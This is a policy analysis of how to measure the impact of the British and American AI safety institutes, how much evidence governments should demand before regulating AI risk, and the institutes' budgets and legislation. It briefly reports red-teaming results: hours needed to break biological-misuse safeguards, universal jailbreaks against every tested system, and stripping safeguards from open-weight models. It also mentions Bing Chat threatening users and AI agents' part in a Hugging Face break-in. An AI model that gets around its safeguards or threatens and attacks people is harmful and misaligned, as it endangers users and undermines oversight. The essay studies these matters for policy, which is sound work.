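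AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also measures how long an expert needs to get past a system's safeguards, which is a better measure than a count of flaws. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a method that was already public, and more than seven hours to get past the second's, using a new one. That is about 40 times as much effort, which would probably put off many attackers.

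AISI can't claim credit for all of this improvement. Companies had added several new layers of protection in the meantime, and AISI's report doesn't separate the institute's contribution from theirs. AISI also reports that safeguards against biological misuse improved more than others, and that some new systems were still easy to break. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and cheaply strip of safeguards. According to AISI's report, these models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A fix to a closed model may therefore delay harm rather than prevent it. AISI argues that the delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare, which seems right, but its value depends on whether they use that time.

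Larger numbers can be less informative. AISI's review of its year mentions an exercise with the company Gray Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. Like the figure of 54 terrorist plots, this total doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or what people would have known without the exercise.

### How to measure what an institute changed

None of these accounts includes an estimate of how safe the products would have been without the institutes. A partial estimate would be fairly easy to get. Before government testers start, a developer could give an independent reviewer a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. If the testers then find 12 flaws and nine are on the list, the institute can fairly claim three new discoveries.

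The overlap can also be used to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. The developer had found nine of the testers' 12 flaws, or 75%. If the 40 flaws it found were also 75% of the total, there would be about 53. The two teams together know of 43, so about ten would remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws, but it would show legislators the value of more testing better than a list of successes does.

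How much a government institute adds would also change over time. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If developers' own tests improve faster than the government's, an institute could keep finding flaws while adding less and less. It might add more if it concentrates on areas where companies lack expertise, such as national security.

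An institute could also run an experiment to find out whether its testing strengthens safeguards. Institutes rarely have enough staff to test everything at once, so the institute could choose at random which of a developer's safeguards to test first. Before it tested the rest, a separate team would measure how many hours it took to break each safeguard. If the ones already tested took much longer to break, the testing would be the likely reason. Developers might apply what they learned from one safeguard to the others, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The experiment would measure the strength of safeguards rather than harm, but GAO found that most information programmes could not measure their effects much further than that either.

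Laws and audits are harder to evaluate. Comparing countries doesn't work well when companies sell the same models everywhere. If a law covers only developers above a certain size, researchers could compare them with developers just below that size, but so few companies build the most capable models that one unusual company could determine the result.

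## How much evidence to demand before acting on AI risk

People who agree on what the tests, trials and incident records show can still disagree about what governments should do now. Some want strong evidence of serious harm before a government restricts AI companies. Others think such evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to act on AI risk face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about new risks and ways of reducing them is slow to emerge. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or even harmful measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

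Bengio and colleagues say evidence arrives slowly partly because of gaps in the science. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and test results often fail to predict how it behaves in real use. Companies also know things about their models that they don't share. Major laws typically take years to pass, while the best models improve significantly from month to month.

Bengio and colleagues also find only limited evidence that current ways of managing AI risk work in practice, so a government could become certain of a danger and still not know which rule would reduce it.

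### The case for a high standard

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for caution about regulation. They start by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade.

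Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and research could determine whether it is. They include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend.

They also distrust attempts to put a probability on such a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A cost-benefit calculation based on these estimates can justify almost any policy.

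Restrictions also have downsides. Requiring licences for powerful models could leave a few companies in control of AI, and their failures would then affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor add the principle from liberal political thought that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argues that a rule needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens the makers of a tool rather than those who misuse it, or bypasses the normal process of government. Its best historical example is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed building in a way for officials to read private messages, because criminals might use the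 technology. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Legislatures have limited time, so concern about speculative harms such as AI takeover could also crowd out attention to more familiar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, job losses, discrimination, surveillance and growing inequality will matter far more than catastrophes.

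A weak case can also create opponents. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the debate over the bill united sceptics of AI risk into a political camp. It included companies protecting their profits and scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on arguments that convinced only people who already shared its assumptions.

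*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two influential critics of the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote with colleagues that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The disagreement over how much evidence to demand was therefore within the Democratic Party as well as between the parties.

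The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that governments can set speculative risks apart and give them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection. "Speculative" describes what people know about a danger, not how bad it would be, and astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by taking more measurements. But Narayanan and Kapoor want more measurement too, and they support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and funding for research on AI risks, while keeping their high standard for restrictions.

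### Why a high standard can keep the evidence weak

Casper and colleagues agree that good policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that acts only on it will keep neglecting the same risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that other developers could learn from. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group, but subtle differences in how it describes people from different groups are harder to spot. And an unprecedented danger leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

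The evidence is skewed, but it may not always understate the danger. In a laboratory trial of AI help for novices, experts expected a much larger effect than the researchers found. AI companies can also gain from the impression that their models are extraordinarily powerful.

Casper and colleagues then distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these can supply the missing evidence.

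They list 15 process goals for governments, including model registration, which would require developers to tell the government about their most advanced systems, even those used only internally. Officials would then know how many such systems exist and who runs them. They need this information to judge whether a given number of failures is high or low.

Independent risk assessment would require developers to commission a report from an outside body describing what it found, what methods it used and how much access it had. Developers could no longer publish only the results favorable to them, and readers could tell a thorough inspection from a brief one.

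Incident reporting would reveal failures and near misses that news-based records leave out. Companies now have reasons not to write them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opponent in court. A legal duty to keep and submit records would make it riskier for companies to stay silent.

An example with invented numbers shows why people can reasonably demand less evidence for a process rule. Suppose a licensing rule costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if a certain danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the rule is worth having when:

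p × $20 billion > $1 billion, or p > 5%

A reporting law costs only $20 million. If the danger is real, the law has an even chance of revealing it in time for the government to adopt licensing, for a net gain of $19 billion. If the danger isn't real, there is a 5% chance that the reports cause a false alarm and the government spends the $1 billion for nothing. The reporting law is worth having when:

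p × 0.5 × $19 billion > $20 million + (1 − p) × 0.05 × $1 billion, or p > 0.7%

Someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 4% should both support the reporting law and oppose licensing. They can agree on this without settling who is right, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. But at 20%, adopting licensing immediately is worth $3 billion, compared with about $1.8 billion for the reporting law, so people who think disaster is likely will see reporting as a poor substitute.

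The argument depends on process rules being cheap, and Casper and colleagues seem too confident that they all are. Extra registration paperwork is a small burden, but a thorough outside assessment of every advanced model could be expensive. One of the 15 goals would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. This could expose the company to large damages, so it could fairly regard the goal as more than a request for information.

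### Testing the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation long after it was needed. They print passages from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. The three sound alike, but someone who sincerely found the evidence weak would write much the same thing, so the resemblance shows only that people can misuse the argument.

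The history of tobacco makes the comparison look weaker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The first compulsory warning on cigarette packets came in 1966.

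A death rate 52% higher among smokers than non-smokers is easy to detect. If 1% of non-smokers die in a year, a study with 100,000 people in each group would record about 1,000 deaths among non-smokers and 1,520 among smokers, a gap of more than ten standard errors. The tobacco companies were asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody can make the same calculation for an AI catastrophe, because there are no cases to count, so a person who says that the evidence is missing may be correct.

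The comparison fits better where AI has already done harm, but people who demand evidence don't all accept the same harms as proven. Bommasani and colleagues count scams, fake intimate images and bias among the risks with clear evidence, while Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, dismissing action on AI discrimination for lack of "massive evidence".

Fossil fuels are a closer parallel to the rarer dangers, because most of the damage still lay in the future when the early warnings came. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by 25% by 2000 and linked the rise to melting ice caps and higher seas. According to Bommasani and colleagues, ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Waiting for visible damage was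 a mistake because the models were good. But those models rested on well-understood physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

AI companies also differ from tobacco and oil companies in what they tell the public. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Tobacco companies didn't volunteer findings like that. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share the motives of those industries. Still, AI companies know more about their products than anyone else, and one that publishes some alarming results may withhold others. The comparison therefore supports compulsory disclosure, but it gives little reason to believe that the danger is large.

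It also relies on cases chosen because the danger turned out to be real. Someone could make an opposing list of technologies that governments restricted without good reason, such as encryption. A fair test would include every technology where people argued about the evidence, whatever happened later.

### Evidence other than observed harm

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three senior academics to lead the work that became the California Report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position. They want policy to follow the evidence, but they also count modelling, simulations, tests that try to make a system fail, and comparisons with past technologies as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

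They use the early internet to show how waiting can do harm. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised 5–10% of computers on the internet within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained even after that, and they became harder to remove as the network grew.

Bommasani and colleagues, like many sceptics, also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial with novices measured this directly, because its comparison group could use the internet.

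This broader standard is more sensible than waiting for a disaster, but people can still disagree about what evidence meets it. The nuclear example is easy because physicists had a well-tested theory. A simulation of an AI-assisted attack requires many more guesses, and a politician can choose the simulation with the most convenient ones.

A trusted scientific body might limit that kind of selection. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, says that many researchers produce evidence and the international report brings it together, but that no established process helps experts agree. He proposes that NeurIPS, a large annual AI research conference, take on the task, modeled on the UN's climate panel, whose scientists debate until they agree or state their uncertainty on a fixed scale. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI experts will agree, because the two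 camps start from different worldviews that evidence is unlikely to reconcile.

Experts may find it easier to agree on what would change their minds. Some AI companies have already made "if-then" commitments to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A law could work the same way. Legislators who expect no model to reach the threshold would give up little by voting for the law, and those who expect a model to reach it soon would have a rule ready in time. The debate would then be about whether a particular test result meets the threshold, which is at least a narrower question.

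### Whether a law that gathers evidence can win both sides

Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the California Report disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is, but they all favour more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both camps supported, such as transparency and auditing. They blame the federal government's difficulty in passing laws and coordinating agencies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft AI bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that was circulating in June 2026, though the draft does not commit any legislator to vote for it.

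Opponents may also fear what the evidence will be used for. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends transparency laws as the right place to start because they would provide evidence for stricter rules later. Anyone who opposes stricter rules could take that as a reason to vote against a transparency law. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. This is a good answer in principle, but it won't reassure a company that expects one frightening report to outweigh many unremarkable ones. Transformer, by contrast, argues that Amodei's proposals are too mild for the catastrophe he warns of.

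A reporting law doesn't guarantee useful reports either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty's scope is legally uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say that the new transparency and reporting rules are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

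California's SB 53, a law that mainly gathers evidence, won over an important opponent of a stricter bill. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter bill, SB 1047, and three months after the California Report appeared. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them choose most of their own safeguards.

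The milder design may not be the only reason, since the evidence of danger had also grown in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

SB 53 is much weaker evidence of bipartisan support. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each chamber of California's legislature, so they could pass the bill without Republican votes. A federal reporting law would be a harder test, because most bills need votes from both parties to pass the Senate.

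## How the British and American AI institutes have fared in budgets and law

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023. Neither institute can force a developer to cooperate, but both have found flaws in leading models that companies then fixed. Three years later, the British institute (AISI) has several times as much money as the American one (CAISI) and more influence inside its own government. If results build political support, the institutes' results should explain at least part of that gap.

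### How far apart they are

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, before it had results to show. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech.

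The Biden administration put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the change reflected a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name fits President Trump's order to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in official documents, which MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes.

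Published estimates of the funding gap between AISI and CAISI differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The estimates seem to differ because only the first includes a loan to CAISI. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a federal fund for modernising government technology has lent it another $10 million, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's funding with the loan and 8.8 times its funding without it. The larger ratio is the better guide to political support, because Congress didn't vote for the loan.

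### Three years at $10 million

| Fiscal year | Decision or proposal | Amount for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Appropriation | $10 million |
| 2025 | Appropriation | $10 million |
| 2026 | Appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | Trump administration's request | $28 million |
| 2027 | House Appropriations Committee | Up to $15 million |
| 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year |
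| 2027 to 2029 | Authorisation in the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million a year |

Only the first three rows are money that CAISI has received. The American fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

For fiscal 2025 the Biden administration asked for $47.7 million more for NIST's work on AI, and more than 90 organisations backed the request, but CAISI's funding did not change. The statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. It allotted "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI but set no minimum for it.

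In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other signatories asked the House to increase CAISI's budget (ARI, 2026). Universities, think tanks, software companies and a software trade association supported the letter, but no leading AI developer signed it. The number of signatures seems to be a poor guide to what Congress will do. A letter from more than 90 organisations won CAISI nothing in 2025, while the House committee offered an increase after the 2026 letter, which had 26 signatories. The White House had also asked for more money by then, so the second letter may have made no difference.

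The Trump administration's request is surprisingly generous to CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation to NIST's advisers, shows that CAISI's budget would rise from $11 million (slightly more than the $10 million appropriated) to $28 million, while funding for NIST's laboratories would fall from $844 million to $729 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) then provided up to $15 million for CAISI, little more than half the request, and told NIST to use part of it for grants on the security and location of AI chips. The increase for testing could therefore be well below $5 million.

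The president has asked for more money for CAISI, and the House committee has offered less. The opposite happened to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a programme in the same budget that helps small and medium-sized manufacturers through centres across the country. The administration asked Congress to give it nothing in 2027, but the committee kept all $175 million, citing "bicameral and bipartisan congressional support". Members of both parties have manufacturers in their districts who would notice if the help stopped.

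Projects chosen by individual members of Congress did even better. NIST's main research account grew by $392 million in 2026, but according to Gates and Szakal's figures, these projects took $405 million of the account and funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13 million. Including construction, the projects received $663 million, 66 times CAISI's appropriation. Congress was willing to spend much more through NIST, but mostly on projects that members could show their constituents. Campbell's work on visible benefits would predict this, although these budget figures can't show whether evidence of results also helped the manufacturing programme.

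### A bill with no opponents and no law

CAISI's supporters have been trying since 2024 to write it into law. That year the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. A House bill with a similar aim also passed committee, but neither bill became law. Two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, reintroduced the Senate bill on 26 February 2026.

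According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the revived bill would have NIST develop ways to attack and defend AI systems in tests, and guard against the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and cyber attacks. Much of the rest of the bill has little to do with safety, including prizes for industry, public datasets and a review of federal rules that might be slowing innovation. Such provisions can attract legislators who wouldn't spend time on a testing institute alone, but they also give others more to object to.

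In the House, the main bill is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for six years. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

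Accounts of what blocked the $100 million differ. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that a procedural rule stopped attempts to exceed the House Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. It says this happened before anyone formally introduced the amendments, but Roll Call and FedScoop report that Obernolte offered his and withdrew it. The explanations may still be compatible. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorise CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the larger amount.

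The unanimous vote is limited evidence of support for CAISI, because the committee also approved most of the other bills before it that day unanimously, including one on making federal data easier to use for training AI. A member could vote yes without spending any money or upsetting anyone. CAISI's supporters have not yet won anything that would require members to give something up, such as time on the House floor or part of another programme's budget.

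In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also published a draft of a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models. Most Democrats thought that restriction was too broad, and Transformer reports that it all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress. The CAISI funding therefore stalled because of a dispute over a separate issue, much as PEPFAR's renewal had stalled over abortion.

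Authorisation would be worth having even without more money. Without it, an administration that wanted to close CAISI would not face the legal obstacle that helped states defend FEMA's BRIC grants. H.R. 9363 would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. But a statute wouldn't make an administration listen to CAISI's findings.

### The reasons supporters gave

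In 2026, supporters from both parties publicly gave various reasons for funding CAISI or establishing it in law, but few concerned its results.

| Speaker | Month | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte, Republican | January | Model testing gives regulators tools, and the work needs continuity |
| Michael Kratsios, White House science director | January | Technical standards help AI spread through industry |
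| Cantwell, Democrat | February | American leadership and competitiveness |
| Young, Republican | February | American values and innovation |
| ARI and other signatories | April | American leadership, standards and public trust |
| Trahan, Democrat | June | Threats to national security, safety and jobs |
| Erin Houchin, Republican | June | Competition with China |
| Kratsios | July | Testing needs skilled people, who cost money |
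| Obernolte | July | The break-in at Hugging Face |

Trahan and Houchin were speaking about the whole Great American AI Act, of which CAISI was one part. The table also relies on press statements, short news quotations and one letter, so the speakers may have made other arguments in private.

None of these statements mentions a flaw that CAISI found or a product that its work made safer. The supporters could have cited the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found and OpenAI quickly fixed, a good example that a legislator could explain in two sentences. ARI's closest example is the wide adoption of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which shows that organisations use NIST's work, but not that it prevents harm.

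Technical standards and competition with other countries were the reasons that most easily won support from both parties. Cantwell and Young could support the same bill without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The budget request uses similar language about speeding up American innovation and increasing the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and it also lists tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

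CAISI's way of winning support could limit its safety work later. An institute that exists to help American companies compete has an obvious reason to publish the weaknesses of a Chinese model, as CAISI did in a 2025 report on DeepSeek. It has less reason to publish the weaknesses of an American model, though those may matter more for safety.

In January, Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at". But by July he was telling lawmakers that it needed money to recruit people for testing, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The hearing took place a day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and Obernolte told him that the incident underlined the urgency of CAISI's mission. However, Kratsios was answering a friendly question from the sponsor of CAISI's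 bill, so he may only have been agreeing.

Obernolte's argument from the attack relies on evidence of danger and doesn't show that a larger CAISI would have prevented the break-in. Nobody at the hearing seems to have been bothered by this gap, and an incident in the news probably persuades more legislators than a list of repaired flaws. But the argument also commits CAISI's supporters to a claim they may have trouble defending, because if Congress pays for a bigger institute and another attack follows, opponents can ask what the money achieved.

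### What happened to CAISI's staff and its findings

The administration was weakening CAISI while legislators were praising it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that Burns was highly respected by colleagues, and that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

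In May the Commerce Department gave no explanation when it took down part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why.

CAISI kept testing, but its tests seem to have had little effect on the government's main decisions about AI models, which included restricting exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline. Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with the company. But the decision to restrict exports came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the chief of staff and several business leaders.

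The studies of Brazilian mayors and American cities tested whether officials use evidence once they have it. In Washington, the administration that CAISI reports to also decides whether anyone outside government can see its evidence, which is a separate problem from a small budget. Without published assessments, members of Congress can't easily judge CAISI's work or use it to argue for a larger appropriation. Developers can still announce what CAISI found in their products, but they will prefer to publicize findings that make them look careful.

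A law requiring CAISI to publish summaries of its assessments, except for details that would help attackers, might do more to build long-term support for the center than another $10 million in funding.

In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president would bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an institute can gain influence over decisions while losing the independence that makes people outside government trust it.

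### Whether results explain the gap

AISI appears to have more results to show than CAISI. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has also published much of its testing, including its work on cyberattacks and safeguards, while CAISI has had to stop publishing its own.

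The order of events is the main reason to doubt that the institutes' results explain the difference in their budgets. AISI received its first £100 million before it had tested a model, and spent it on staff and computers, which then produced results. CAISI started with about a tenth as much and produced fewer results. If money leads to results, budgets and results would be strongly linked even if results had no effect on budgets.

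Even the missing CAISI findings are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the two companies' documents listed 12 vulnerabilities found by AISI, and that CAISI finds vulnerabilities at the same rate for each dollar but has a sixth of the money. CAISI would be expected to find two. If findings occur independently, the chance that it would find none is:

e^(−2) ≈ 0.14

An equally efficient but much smaller institute would have no results to show about one time in seven. CAISI may also have found problems that the companies didn't list.

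A better test would track whether one institute's budget rises after good results, and CAISI's history allows a rough version. Four months after OpenAI and Anthropic publicly credited CAISI with prompting fixes to their products, Congress gave it the same $10 million as before. This is only weak evidence that results didn't help, because appropriators settle much of each bill months before it passes. The administration then asked for $28 million, but it cited competition and future testing rather than CAISI's existing findings.

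Results may still have helped AISI keep its funding, because a new government looking for savings could more easily have closed an institute that had found nothing. But AISI doesn't publish an estimate of its own impact, so ministers who wanted to judge it by the harm it had prevented would have had little evidence.

### Other explanations for AISI's advantage

Support from the head of government seems to explain the institutes' budgets and legal standing more than their results do. Sunak made AI safety a personal cause and held an international summit on it in 2023. Under Labour, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Kratsios supports CAISI, but others in the same White House removed its director.

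The two political systems make this difference larger. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, has no statute of its own. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, which very rarely changes the government's spending plans, so an institute that persuades the prime minister and the Treasury gets its budget. CAISI needs the White House, the House and the Senate to agree every year. An institute is easier to build quickly under the British system, but a prime minister who lost interest could also cut AISI without winning a hard vote.

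Talking about national security doesn't explain why AISI is much richer than CAISI. Both governments removed "Safety" from their institute's name within a few months of each other in 2025, and AISI was already much richer by then. The change may have helped each institute survive under a new party, and it was followed by the first large increase that any Trump budget had proposed for CAISI. Beyond the new name, AISI has working links with Britain's security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Those agencies can use its findings and may speak up for it inside government.

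Technical reputation also explains little. People in Washington widely regard CAISI's staff as some of the best technical talent in the federal government. They include Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on getting models to do what their developers intend. This reputation hasn't brought CAISI much money or much say in decisions. It may still have helped, since Obernolte and Kratsios both treat the staff's skill as worth paying for.

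CAISI's place in government may be part of the problem. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with delaying a product on safety grounds. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the departments responsible for defence or diplomacy. But AISI also sits in a department that promotes technology, so this can't be the whole explanation. Access to decision-makers probably matters more than which department an institute sits in.

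With only two institutes and at least five possible causes, nobody can work out how much each cause contributed. The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations. AISI's results can't explain its founding budget, which came before them, and good staff and a security-minded name haven't been enough for CAISI.

Both institutes have survived a change of governing party. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about 1% of what NIST's laboratories receive, and its low cost may have given the new administration little reason to close it.

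### What Congress has done since October

CAISI began fiscal 2027 without a new budget. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that a stopgap law funded the government until 11 December. Such laws generally continue spending at the previous year's rate, which for CAISI is $10 million a year. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, describes a proposal of $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, more than the administration requested but less than the House committee's $1.3 billion.

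H.R. 9363 also has little time left. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to start again in a very different Congress. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November's elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

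The newest proposals would do far more than give CAISI a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, as the strongest. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce secretary block the release of dangerous models. CAISI could require developers to limit how quickly their models' abilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Most of these powers would take effect after 18 months.

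An institute with those powers would need a much larger budget, since Obernolte already considers $20 million a year too little for voluntary testing. It would also face more determined opponents. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but a company that welcomes a tester whose advice it can ignore may still resist one that can stop a product launch. CAISI's support has been weak so far partly because its work has not threatened anyone's interests.

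Cooperation between the parties may be getting harder as the proposals get stronger. Trahan has rewritten her part of the earlier bipartisan draft, now called the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

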